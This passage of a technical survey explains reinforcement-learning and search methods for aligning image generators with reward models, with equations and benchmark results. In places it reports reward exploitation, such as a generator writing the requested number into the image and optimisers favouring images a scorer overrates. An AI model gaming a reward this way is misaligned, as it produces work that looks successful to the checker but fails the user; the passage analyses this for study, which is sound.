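Each step is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², so the gradient of its log-probability is (x_{t−1} − μ) · ∇μ / σ². The difference x_{t−1} − μ is the noise that the sampler added at that step. A positive reward for the finished image moves μ towards the sampled x_{t−1}, which makes the same path more likely next time, and a negative reward moves μ away from it.

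Individual estimates of this gradient are very noisy. Subtracting a constant from the reward can greatly reduce the noise, and it leaves the expected gradient unchanged because ∇log p averages to zero. Black and colleagues subtract a running average of the rewards for the same prompt, then divide by the standard deviation of those rewards. The result, called the advantage, A, measures how much higher an image's reward is than usual for its prompt.

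The formula assumes that the current weights produced the images, so after one update the images are out of date. To get several updates from each batch, DDPO compares the new weights with the old ones that drew the images:

ρ_t = p_new(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

Multiplying each step's gradient by this importance ratio corrects for the change, but the correction becomes unreliable as the new and old weights move apart. DDPO therefore uses the clipped objective from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For each step, it maximises

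min( ρ_t · A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip limits the ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. For an image with a positive advantage, raising ρ_t above 1 + ε brings no further gain, so the update stops pushing. Black and colleagues set ε to 0.0001, far smaller than is usual in reinforcement learning.

### The DDPO experiments

In 2023, Black and colleagues tested DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 50 denoising steps per image. Each round used 256 images, split into four groups with one weight update each. The two simplest rewards were the image's JPEG file size and the negative of that size, which favored smaller files. A prompt cannot control file size, because people seldom mention it in captions, but DDPO could. When rewarded for smaller files, the generator removed backgrounds and smoothed what remained.

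To improve aesthetic quality, the generator was trained on prompts naming 45 common animals. After 20,000 queries to the LAION aesthetic predictor, the average score for 50 images of "wolf" rose from 5.95 to 6.63. Universal guidance, which uses the predictor's gradient while generating each image, reached 6.14 and took almost two minutes per image, compared with four seconds for the trained generator. The comparison covers only one prompt because universal guidance was so slow.

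For the text-alignment reward, which used a VLM's descriptions, the prompts combined the same 45 animals with riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. The base model never succeeded on some of these prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on such a prompt alone would probably have failed, because no image would have earned a useful reward. The dolphin images improved because the generator learned about riding bikes from prompts with other animals.

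The training also affected prompts the generator had not seen. The aesthetic score rose almost as much for 38 new animals as for the training animals, but less for 50 everyday objects such as toasters. For text alignment, Black and colleagues show convincing images of new animals and of a new activity, "taking an exam", but give no measurements. They also found that the generator sometimes exploited the reward, in one case by writing the requested number in the picture.

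Training had to allow for classifier-free guidance, which most diffusion and flow generators use to follow prompts more closely. At every step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the sampler starts from the prediction without the prompt and moves towards and beyond the one with it. When Black and colleagues trained only the prediction with the prompt, images deteriorated rapidly after the first round, probably because the balance between the two predictions had changed. They solved this by training the combined prediction.

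DPOK, developed at the same time, also applies a policy gradient to the denoising steps but adds a KL penalty. Its developers mostly trained a separate generator for each prompt, with ImageReward as the reward. Black and colleagues trained a single generator on four of DPOK's prompts, including "four wolves in the park", and scored higher than DPOK's published results after 20,000 queries. DPOK's penalty sacrifices some reward by design, so a higher score alone does not show that DDPO is the better method.

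### Making a flow model random

A flow model's sampling path is deterministic, so DDPO's importance ratio has no simple formula and the generator has little chance to try alternatives. Flow-GRPO (Liu et al., 2025) solves both problems by adding noise at each sampling step.

Write v for the velocity that the network predicts. The network's estimate of the noise in the current image is n = x_t + (1 − t)·v. For a step of length Δt towards the image, the random sampler computes

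x_{t−Δt} = x_t − [v + (σ² / 2t)·n]·Δt + σ·√Δt·z

where z is fresh Gaussian noise and σ sets its strength. With σ = 0 this is the ordinary deterministic step. Otherwise, the sampler removes extra predicted noise to make room for the fresh noise. The strength matters in practice. With very little noise, the reward rose slowly, and with too much, the images became so poor that the reward fell to zero.

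Liu and colleagues also generate training images in 10 steps, although they still use 40 when testing the generator. The 10-step images have blurred details and shifted colours, but training only requires comparisons between images made the same way, and a picture with the right number of cups can still score higher than one with the wrong number. Using 10 steps made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. Cutting to five steps brought no consistent further gain.

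### Advantages from a group of images

PPO normally trains a second network to predict the expected reward, which serves as the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from language model training, uses the average of a group instead. Flow-GRPO draws 24 images for each prompt and gives image i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

For a group of four images with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √0.1875, or about 0.433. The correct image gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong image gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update therefore makes the successful path more likely and the three failures less likely. The advantages always sum to zero, whereas reward-weighted regression gave every image a positive weight.

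If all four rewards are 0, their mean and standard deviation are also 0. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is 0. The reward then provides no gradient, and any KL penalty can only pull the generator back towards the base model. The same happens whenever all the rewards in a group are equal, such as when every image is correct.

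This is a serious problem when the generator rarely succeeds. If it gets a prompt right 10% of the time, about 8% of groups of 24 images contain no correct image. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, about 98% of groups contain none. Partial credit helps because it can distinguish a near miss from a complete failure.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards, so 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 give exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. A tiny difference in a VLM's confidence can therefore change the weights as much as the difference between a correct and an incorrect image.

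### What Flow-GRPO achieved

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts from GenEval's templates, with more prompts for the skills the base model lacked. Those skills improved the most.

| GenEval category | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
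| Colours of two objects | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |

Training on 20,000 prompts for signs with specified words raised a separate generator's text accuracy from 59% to 92% on 1,000 test prompts. In both cases, training included a KL penalty, which also protected image quality.

The same detection pipeline produced both the training reward and the GenEval test score, so tests on content left out of training are more informative. Liu and colleagues trained a generator on 60 kinds of object and tested it on 20 others, where its GenEval score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. They also trained on counts of two to four and tested on counts of five and six, where accuracy rose from 13% to 48%. Some of what the generator learned about counting therefore extended to larger numbers, but it still failed more than half the time.

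On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different kinds of objects and relations, the score for positions in the image plane rose from 0.29 to 0.54, and the score for numbers of objects rose from 0.59 to 0.68. The score for texture, which the training had not covered, fell from 0.73 to 0.72. The gains were again largest for the skills that the training covered.

Liu and colleagues also compared Flow-GRPO with simpler ways of using the same groups of images. One fine-tuned the generator on the best image in each group, another used reward-weighted regression, and a third used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs, in this case the best and worst images. Flow-GRPO did best. DPO came second when the generator regularly produced new images for it, while reward-weighted regression did not improve over training.

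### Sampling in proportion to the reward

Zhang and colleagues train the generator to produce each image with probability proportional to its reward, R, because only maximising the reward can make the images less varied. Their method, diffusion alignment with GFlowNets (DAG), uses ideas from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which researchers first developed for tasks such as proposing varied molecules.

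DAG adds a network that learns a positive number F for each noisy image, which represents the total reward reachable through it. For a finished image, F must equal R. For every step, training tries to satisfy

F(x_t) · p(x_{t−1} | x_t) = F(x_{t−1}) · q(x_t | x_{t−1})

where p is the generator's denoising step and q is the fixed process that adds noise. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. If the equation holds at every step, multiplying it along a path cancels all the values of F except those at the two ends. Adding up all the paths that lead to an image then gives a probability proportional to R.

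A reward designed for clean pictures works poorly on noisy ones. DAG therefore uses the generator to predict the finished image from each noisy one, scores that prediction, and trains the added network to learn only a correction to the score. Training was ineffective without this change. A second version, DAG-KL, trains toward the same target with a clipped policy gradient.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, both versions of DAG reached an average aesthetic score of 7.66, compared with 6.32 for DDPO and 6.19 for DPOK. All the methods used the same number of generated images, but DAG also scores a predicted image at each of the 50 steps, so it queries the reward far more often. Black and colleagues measured progress in reward queries because these are the main bottleneck in many applications. By that measure, DAG's advantage could shrink or disappear when each score requires a call to a large VLM.

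Zhang and colleagues also compared how varied the generators' images were, using a statistical distance between two batches of 2,048 images from the same generator. Batches from a generator with more varied output tend to differ more, so a larger distance suggests more variety.

| Reward | DDPO: reward, variety | DAG: reward, variety | DAG-KL: reward, variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 6.33, 13.6 | 6.63, 14.1 | 6.50, 13.6 |
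| ImageReward | 0.29, 26.0 | 0.51, 44.9 | 0.48, 30.4 |
| HPSv2 | 0.29, 19.5 | 0.30, 18.0 | 0.30, 21.9 |

DAG did better than DDPO on both measures in most cases, although its basic version produced less varied images than DDPO on HPSv2. The comparison uses DDPO's final weights but the earliest saved DAG weights that beat DDPO's reward. It therefore shows that DAG can reach the same reward without losing more variety than DDPO, but it doesn't show how varied DAG's images are at the much higher scores it reaches later.

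Sampling in proportion to the reward is also closer to maximising the score than it sounds. Rewards must be positive, so Zhang and colleagues set R = exp(100·r), where r is the original score. An image that scores 0.1 higher on the aesthetic predictor should then be about 22,000 times as likely. This is similar to a KL penalty with a very small β, except that the basic target does not include the base model's probabilities.

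### Matching differences in reward

PRDP, or proximal reward difference prediction, is a method from 2024 that aims directly for the KL-penalised optimum. Taking the logarithm of that optimum and rearranging gives

r(x) = β·log( p(x) / p_base(x) ) + β·log Z

The term with Z is unknown, but it is the same for every image made for one prompt, so subtracting one image's equation from another's removes it. PRDP therefore trains on pairs, adjusting the generator until the difference between the two log-ratios, multiplied by β, equals the difference in reward. If one image scores 1, the other scores 0 and β is 0.5, the log-ratios should differ by 2, which means the better image's probability relative to the other's should increase by a factor of 7.4. PRDP calculates the log-ratios from the denoising steps and limits the size of each update.

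Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, apply the same idea to whole groups. They subtract a weighted group average from both the rewards and the log-ratios, which again removes Z. They estimate each log-ratio without storing the denoising path, by adding noise to the finished image and comparing how accurately the new and old weights predict its velocity.

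### Training on finished images

*DiffusionNFT* (2025) also works by adding noise back to finished images, and it needs no probabilities. DDPO and Flow-GRPO store the intermediate images of each path and depend on a random sampler. DiffusionNFT needs only the finished images and their rewards, so any sampler can produce the images.

The method first converts each reward into a number s between 0 and 1. An average image for its prompt gets 0.5, a much better one gets 1 and a much worse one gets 0. It then adds noise to the image, as in ordinary training, which gives a true velocity u for the network to predict. Write v_old for the velocity that the old weights predict and v for the prediction of the weights in training. In the simplest setting, the loss is

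s·‖v − u‖² + (1 − s)·‖(2·v_old − v) − u‖²

The first term trains the network on good images in the usual way. The second term uses 2·v_old − v, which is the new prediction v reflected through the old prediction v_old. Pulling this reflection towards a bad image pushes the new prediction away from that image.

Suppose velocity is one-dimensional and a noisy image is equally likely to lead to a good picture, with velocity +1, or a bad one, with velocity −1. The old network predicts the average, 0. The good picture's loss, (v − 1)², and the bad picture's loss, (−v + 1)², are both smallest at v = 1, so both examples steer the network towards the good picture. If every image in a group earns the same reward, every s is 0.5 and the loss is smallest at v = v_old, so the network again learns nothing from that group.

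When the researchers removed the second term, which uses the bad examples, the reward collapsed almost immediately. They also found that the weights used to generate training images should change gradually, because replacing them with the newest weights after every round made training unstable.

DiffusionNFT raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. On four separate rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in elapsed time. Their starting scores are not comparable, because DiffusionNFT does not use classifier-free guidance. The generator scores 0.24 without guidance and 0.63 with it, so part of DiffusionNFT's gain replaces what guidance would have provided. Without guidance, the trained generator also makes one prediction per step instead of two.

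The researchers then trained one generator on five rewards, starting with preference and similarity scores and adding GenEval and written text later. It scored 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on text, while the Flow-GRPO generator trained only on GenEval scored 0.95 on GenEval and 0.66 on text. Scores not used in training also rose. ImageReward reached 1.49, compared with 0.85 for the base model with guidance.

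The approach has since spread to other generators. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) adapts it to models that predict the average velocity over an interval rather than the velocity at one point. But Zhu and colleagues warn that these methods measure each update against weights that also change during training, so many small updates can take the generator far from the base model and make it more likely to exploit errors in the reward.

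### Credit for individual denoising steps

Flow-GRPO gives every step in a path the same advantage, although early steps mainly shape the content and late ones the fine detail. Broad shapes emerge from the noise first because they hold most of the energy in natural images. If an early step introduces an error that later steps correct, the finished image gets a high reward, and training reinforces the error as well as the correction.

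*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) gives each step credit for its own contribution. From every noisy image, the generator predicts the finished image in five quick steps, and the reward scores the prediction. The credit for a step is the change in this score. If the predictions along a path score 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the three steps get +0.3, −0.1 and +0.5. These add up to the total improvement of 0.7, but the middle step now gets negative credit for lowering the score.

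All images in a group start from the same noise, so differences in reward come only from the random denoising steps. The method subtracts the average change and divides by the standard deviation, both computed over all steps and images together. Normalizing each step separately would exaggerate the small changes near the end, and it slowed training.

The new method learned faster than Flow-GRPO and ended with a higher reward in three of four settings, even when measured in elapsed time. The effect on the finished generator was smaller. After training on PickScore with guidance, the new method scored 0.71 overall on GenEval, compared with 0.68 for Flow-GRPO, and 0.70 on counting, compared with 0.64. Without guidance, both methods scored 0.60 overall. The new method also needs about ten reward scores per path instead of one, which is manageable with PickScore but could take a lot of compute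 with a large VLM.

These results also show that the choice of training prompts matters. When Savani and colleagues trained a generator with Flow-GRPO on GenEval prompts, using PickScore as the reward, its GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.68. In *DiffusionNFT*'s tests, however, the published Flow-GRPO generator trained on PickScore scored only 0.54 on GenEval. A likely explanation is that its training prompts contained fewer exact counts and positions, so the generator was rewarded less often for getting them right.

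### Reusing rare successes

Flow-GRPO uses each batch of images for one round and then discards it. This is especially wasteful for hard prompts, where a group may contain a single success or none. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps some of the best paths in a buffer, with at most one for each prompt. When a prompt from the buffer comes up again, its stored path replaces one new image in the group. If all the new images fail, the stored success still gives the group a range of rewards. The stored rewards gradually decay, so newer paths replace old ones.

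A stored path comes from older weights, so the usual importance ratio is wrong for it. Comparing the new weights with those older ones made the ratios so extreme that clipping excluded more than 40% of stored samples. OP-GRPO keeps the usual ratio for clipping and multiplies the whole path's contribution by a separate correction. The correction is the path's probability under the weights at the start of the current round, divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. With this correction, the share of clipped samples fell to 11.8%.

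The last few denoising steps caused another difficulty because they add almost no noise, so even a small change in the predicted mean greatly changes the path's probability. OP-GRPO therefore keeps only the earlier part of a stored path and has the current generator redo the final steps. Without either this change or the correction for older weights, training became unstable.

On average, the method matched Flow-GRPO's final results in 34.2% as many training steps. After 1,020 steps, its GenEval score was 0.88, while Flow-GRPO's was 0.68. Their best scores were almost the same, at 0.96 and 0.95. Most images in each step are still new, so the saving comes mainly from needing fewer steps. Using more stored paths sped up training further but made it less stable. The buffer also cannot help with a prompt that the generator has never got right, because there is no success to store.

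## Searching for a high-scoring image without training

A generator can produce better images with its weights unchanged if the user uses more computation for each prompt. Search methods generate many candidate images, score each one with the reward and return the highest-scoring one.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N draws N starting noises, runs the generator on each, scores the finished images with a picker and keeps the highest-scoring one. This takes N generations and N scorings, which can run in parallel. If the base model succeeds with probability p and the picker always chooses a correct image when there is one, the chance of getting a correct image is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A generator that draws the cups and bowl correctly in 10% of attempts then succeeds 81% of the time with 16 images and 99.9% with 64. For a prompt it gets right once in a thousand attempts, the chance with 64 images is only 6%.

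Choosing the best image moves the output away from the base model's distribution, and a short calculation gives the distance. Rank all the images that the base model could draw for a prompt, and write u for the share that score lower than a given image. For a single random image, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is N·u^(N−1), which is also the factor by which selection multiplies the image's original probability. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor:

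KL = log N + (N − 1)·E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N

The last step holds because log u averages −1/N for the best of N images. At N = 16, the KL divergence is 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

This calculation assumes that no two images have the same score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound in general, although earlier papers had treated it as exact. That proof covers language models, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extended the bound to continuous outputs such as images. Ties can make the true divergence much smaller. With a pass-or-fail reward and a base model that passes 10% of the time, best-of-16 diverges from the base model by 1.42 nats, and the divergence cannot exceed log 10, or 2.30 nats, for any N.

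The bound grows with the logarithm of N, so each further gain needs many more images. The table shows this for a reward whose scores follow a bell curve. The win rate is the highest possible chance that the selected image beats a single image from the base model. Beirami and colleagues showed that this chance is N/(N + 1).

| N | KL bound (nats) | Highest win rate | Average gain in standard deviations |
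|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 2.34 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% | 2.83 |

Going from 16 to 256 images costs 16 times as much and raises the average gain by 60%.

When N is large, the picker must also be able to tell the best candidates apart. In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had a VLM score images from 1 to 10 and found ties for first place on more than 80% of prompts. On about 30% of prompts, at least 20 candidates shared the top score, so the choice among them was effectively random. Their method uses these scores to discard the weaker half and give each remaining image a starting rating. It then updates the ratings as the VLM compares the images in pairs.

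Flash-BoN also reduces the compute needed for each candidate. It produces rough drafts by stopping the denoising early, skipping some of the network's layers and estimating the output of others from previous steps. It then runs the remaining steps at full quality only for the winning draft. Within the same running time, this beat ordinary best-of-N on three benchmarks. With one-step generators, the picker can take a large share of the time. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026) replaced a VLM picker with one that needs less compute and, at equal running time, improved GenEval scores by 3.1% for best-of-2 but by only 0.5% for best-of-6.

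### Demon sampling

Best-of-N draws every image independently, so a promising candidate does not influence the next one. Guided search uses the scores so far to decide what to try next.

Yeh, Lee and Chen (2025), in *Training-Free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons*, guide the noise that a random sampler adds at each denoising step. Their method, Demon, proposes K noises at every step, each leading to a different next image. A deterministic sampler completes each of these images, and the reward scores the results. Demon then adds the noises together, giving noise k the weight

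b_k = tanh((R_k − mean score) / τ)

where R_k is its score and τ is usually the standard deviation of the K scores. The tanh function runs from −1 to 1, so a noise that scored above average gets a positive weight, while one that scored below average gets a negative weight that reverses its direction. Demon rescales the sum to the length of ordinary noise, uses it for the real step and discards the K candidates. Over T steps, this takes K × T reward queries, plus the computation needed to complete every candidate.

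Demon reached an average score of 7.35 in 18 minutes per image on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward, compared with 6.32 for best-of-N in the same time and 5.34 for single images from the base model. A run of similar length in the same paper used 16 noises at each of 64 steps, or 1,024 queries. With ImageReward as the reward, Demon scored 1.95 and best-of-N 1.69. The images optimised for aesthetics also scored higher than the base model's on PickScore and HPSv2, but their average ImageReward stayed at about zero.

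Completing the candidates takes most of the time. Yeh and colleagues used a one-step generator for this and reached a score of 7.27 on animal prompts in five minutes, compared with 6.72 for the standard version.

Demon can also work with choices instead of scores. Yeh and colleagues connected it to Gemini Pro and GPT-4 Turbo through the companies' interfaces and gave each VLM a role, such as a journalist who needs an eye-catching picture. A candidate received a reward of 0.5 if the VLM preferred its completed image to the image expected before the step, and −0.5 if not. Of the 16 resulting images, 14 scored higher on PickScore than those made without guidance. One of the researchers also tried to reproduce a photograph of a cat by choosing among 16 candidates at each step. In this single example, the similarity between the generated image and the photograph rose from about 0.6 to 0.71.

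### Evolutionary search over the starting noise

Other methods change only the starting noise. With a deterministic sampler, the same starting noise always produces the same image, and similar noises usually produce similar images. The generator and the reward together map the noise to a score, so the search needs no access to the steps in between.

The noise must remain typical of the noise used to train the generator. A vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers almost always has a length close to √d, and noise of a very different length gives poor images. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for unlikely noise, while other searches only make changes that keep the noise typical.

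In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms*, Jajal, Eliopoulos and colleagues (2025) had the most success with a genetic algorithm called CoSyNE. It starts with a population of random noises, scores the image generated from each one, and selects the noises with higher scores as parents. It then combines the parents' numbers into new noises, makes small random changes, and scores the new images. CoSyNE repeats this process over generations and returns the best image. When two parents are independent Gaussian noises, taking each number from one or the other keeps the new noise typical of Gaussian noise.

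They ran 15 generations of 16 noises on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 200 prompts from DrawBench, a benchmark that includes counting and unusual combinations of objects. CoSyNE's best images had an average ImageReward of 1.61, compared with 1.41 for best-of-240. Two evolution strategies, which replace the population with a bell curve over noises and move it towards high scores, reached 1.39 and 1.26.

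The budgets were not quite equal, because CoSyNE creates 24 candidates for a population of 16. In a longer test, Jajal and colleagues reduced the population so that CoSyNE created only 16 candidates. This version scored 1.57 in 814 seconds per prompt, while best-of-2,500 scored 1.37 in 2,104 seconds, so the extra candidates do not explain the whole lead. But the best-of-2,500 score is surprisingly low, since the paper reports 1.49 for best-of-240 on prompts from the same collection. The two tests may have used different subsets of that collection.

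CoSyNE's population also loses variety quickly as the descendants of a few good noises take over. Over 50 generations, one of the evolution strategies almost caught up, with 1.74 to CoSyNE's 1.78.

### Trust-region search

Schweiger, Cremers and Ram (2026), in *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models*, search around several good noises at once. They use about a fifth of the budget to try random noises and keep the best few as centres. A box around each centre, called the trust region, limits how far new proposals can move. The search changes a random subset of the centre's numbers, generates the images and scores them. It then moves the centres to the best noises found so far across the whole search. A box grows by a factor of 1.5 after repeated improvements and shrinks by the same factor after repeated failures.

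With 400 reward queries per prompt on DrawBench, trust-region search raised the average ImageReward of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 1.62, while best-of-400 reached 1.44. On SDXL-Lightning, a faster generator that takes eight steps, the scores were 1.66 and 1.54. Schweiger and colleagues also tested a simplified form of CMA-ES, a general-purpose evolution strategy from 2001. It scored 1.56 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1.67 on SDXL-Lightning, where it slightly beat their own method. Keeping the boxes at a fixed size lowered trust-region search's score by only 0.02 on each generator, so most of its advantage over best-of-N comes from searching near high-scoring noises.

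### Zeroth-order search for one-step generators

A one-step generator has no later denoising steps to steer, but its starting noise still determines the image. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models*, estimate from scores alone which direction would improve the noise. Their method, ZeNO, is "zeroth-order" because it uses values of the reward but no derivatives. From the current noise z, it makes 16 neighbours

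z_n = √(1 − b)·z + √b·ε_n

where ε_n is fresh Gaussian noise and b is 0.01. The square roots keep the neighbours at the usual length. The generator turns each neighbour into an image with score r_n, and ZeNO averages the changes, weighted by how far each score lies above or below the mean:

direction = average of (r_n − mean score)·ε_n

It moves z in this direction, adds a little random noise and rescales the result to length √d. After 200 rounds, or 3,200 images, it returns the best image it found.

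Kim and colleagues used GenEval's detector as the reward for the one-step generator DMD2. On counting prompts, single images scored 0.163, best-of-N scored 0.838 and ZeNO scored 0.950. Both searches generated the same number of images. On position prompts, best-of-N scored higher than ZeNO, 0.840 to 0.760, and the gap was wider with another generator, SDXL-Turbo, 0.900 to 0.680. Kim and colleagues explain that ZeNO depends heavily on its starting point, and that shifting an object slightly can change the reward abruptly. If all 16 neighbours fail a pass-or-fail check, their scores are equal and the estimated direction is zero. Best-of-N keeps trying unrelated layouts, one of which may be right.

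ZeNO's results for aesthetic scores are less reliable. On SDXL-Turbo, the paper reports average scores of 5.43 for single images and 4.65 for best-of-N. Choosing the image with the highest aesthetic score cannot lower the average this much, so the baseline probably contains an error.

### Comparing guided search with best-of-N

| Search | Generator | Reward | Budget per prompt | Best-of-N | Guided search |
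|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demon | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Aesthetic score | 18 minutes | 6.32 | 7.35 |
| Evolutionary (CoSyNE) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ImageReward | 240 images (more for CoSyNE) | 1.41 | 1.61 |
| Trust-region | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ImageReward | 400 images | 1.44 | 1.62 |
| Trust-region | SDXL-Lightning | ImageReward | 400 images | 1.54 | 1.66 |
| ZeNO | DMD2 | GenEval counting | 3,200 images | 0.838 | 0.950 |
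| ZeNO | DMD2 | GenEval position | 3,200 images | 0.840 | 0.760 |

The gains on ImageReward are modest in terms of human preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.2 means that people would prefer the higher-scoring image about 55% of the time. In every row, the same reward guided the search and measured the result, so some of the gain may come from images that the scorer overrates. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also notes that the benefit of such searches depends on the quality of the evaluator.

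Many papers measure a search's compute by counting only the generator's denoising steps, although one call to a VLM can take longer than a step. Rawal and colleagues compared best-of-N with three guided searches, two of which explore a tree of partly denoised images. When they measured running time instead, best-of-N matched or beat several of them. This is less of a problem for the results in the table, because Demon's comparison used equal time and trust-region search took only 9% longer than best-of-N for the same 400 images.

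An overall score also reveals little about which requirement an image failed, which Mun and colleagues cite as a reason for EPIC's separate checks.

### Rewriting the prompt

A search can also change the prompt. A language model rewrites it, and the generator draws images from the new version. The reward must score these images against the original prompt. If it used the rewritten one, the language model could replace "three red cups to the left of a blue bowl" with "a red cup" and get a perfect score for an image the user did not want.

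Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, use a reward with two parts. One is the gain in aesthetic score over an image made from the original prompt. The other is a penalty for losing the original meaning:

relevance = min(20·cos(original prompt, new image) − 5.6, 0)

where cos is the CLIP similarity. The penalty disappears once the similarity reaches 0.28, and any further reward has to come from beauty. CLIP is weak on counts and positions, so a rewritten prompt that loses the third cup might cost nothing.

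Yun and colleagues train the language model, GPT-2, and leave the generator unchanged. An earlier system, Promptist, used reinforcement learning for the same task and added nearly the same phrases to every prompt. On short prompts of about five words, appending the phrases Promptist added most often worked better than running Promptist. Yun and colleagues train GPT-2 as a GFlowNet, which samples each rewrite with probability proportional to the original language model's probability times exp(r/β). This is the KL-penalised optimum again, applied to prompts, and it should favour good rewrites while keeping them varied.

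At first, the GFlowNet collapsed too. More and more of its neurons became inactive during training, and its rewritten prompts became more similar. The final method, PAG, regularly resets the last layer of the network that estimates future reward. It also trains more often on successful past prompts and provides a learning signal after each word.

Yun and colleagues measured diversity as the average distance between 16 rewrites of the same prompt. With ImageReward as the reward, PAG reached a reward of 0.83 and a diversity of 0.29, compared with 0.81 and 0.20 for the plain GFlowNet and 0.70 and 0.02 for Promptist. PAG's advantage over the plain GFlowNet was mostly in diversity. Its rewrites also transferred to other generators. On Stable Diffusion 3, prompts from a PAG model trained for Stable Diffusion 1.4 earned a reward of 0.95, compared with 0.73 for Promptist's. These experiments did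 not include best-of-N with the original prompt, so it is unclear whether rewriting works better for the same number of images.

### Several rewards at once

A user may care about both beauty and text alignment without knowing in advance how to balance them. One solution is to run a search for each of many weightings, such as 70% beauty and 30% alignment, and let the user choose from the results. *Sample Reward Soups* (2026) calculates the cost for a search that, like Demon, tests several noises at every denoising step. With M rewards, L weightings, N queries per reward at each step and T steps, a prompt needs

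N·T·M·(L − M + 1)

queries. The paper uses 30 queries and 50 steps. For two rewards and 11 weightings, from all of one to all of the other in steps of 10%, this comes to 30,000 queries. Three rewards at the same spacing have 66 weightings and need 288,000.

The method saves queries by sharing scores between weightings. All the searches for a prompt begin with the same noise, so their images remain similar during the early steps. At each of these steps, the method estimates the best direction for each reward separately and averages the directions according to each weighting. Once the images diverge, the method scores each weighting in full. Sharing scores for the first 20 steps reduces the two-reward example to 19,200 queries, 36% fewer than without sharing.

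On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method matched the full search with about 1.8 times fewer queries when it combined the aesthetic score with PickScore, and about 2.7 times fewer when it combined it with HPSv2. The saving applies only to users who want a range of trade-offs. Those who already know the right weighting can add the weighted rewards and run a single search with 3,000 queries.

### When search suits better than training

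Search makes sense when the number of prompts is small. The aesthetic experiment by Black and colleagues used 20,000 reward queries for training, about as many as searching 83 prompts with 240 images each. With more prompts than that, training needs fewer queries, and the trained model generates each image in seconds, while a search can take minutes. This comparison favours training somewhat, because it leaves out the computation needed to update the weights. The generator was also trained on only 45 animals, and a model that has to handle any prompt needs far more training.

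Search is also useful when the reward changes often or a person wants to steer a single picture. Training may be impossible for a generator behind a company's interface. Noise search may be too, if the interface does not let users set the starting noise, but best-of-N and prompt rewriting still work.

Training works better than searching when the base model rarely succeeds, because the generator can apply what it learns from easier prompts to harder ones. Black and colleagues' dolphins on bikes are one example. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) found that a single image from a trained generator did far better than best-of-N on position prompts. A larger search also makes the picker more likely to select a wrong image that it scores too highly.

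Search can be combined with training. Jajal and colleagues ran CoSyNE on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that others had already trained on human preferences, and the average ImageReward was 1.74, compared with 1.71 for the original weights. With best-of-N, the trained weights raised it from 1.49 to 1.54, so the choice of search method mattered more than the training in this test.

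## How optimisation exploits errors in the score

A score can match people's judgements on nine images out of ten and still lead an optimiser to the wrong images. Optimisation makes high-scoring images more likely, including wrong ones that the score rates too highly.

### From a 10% error rate to mostly wrong images

Suppose a picker passes 95% of correct images and 10% of wrong ones. Best-of-16 returns an image that passed, or a random one if none did. If the base model draws a prompt correctly 30% of the time, 28.5% of its images are correct and pass, and 7% are wrong and pass, so about 80% of the passing images are correct. At least one of the 16 almost always passes, so best-of-16 is correct about 80% of the time.

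On a harder prompt, which the base model gets right 2% of the time, 1.9% of images are correct and pass, while 9.8% are wrong and pass, so only 16% of the passing images are correct. Best-of-16 finds a passing image for about 86% of such prompts but returns a correct image for only about 14%.

| Images drawn | Easier prompt: passes | Easier prompt: correct | Harder prompt: passes | Harder prompt: correct |
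|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 30% | 12% | 2% |
| 4 | 83% | 67% | 39% | 6% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 80% | 86% | 14% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 80% | over 99.9% | 16% |

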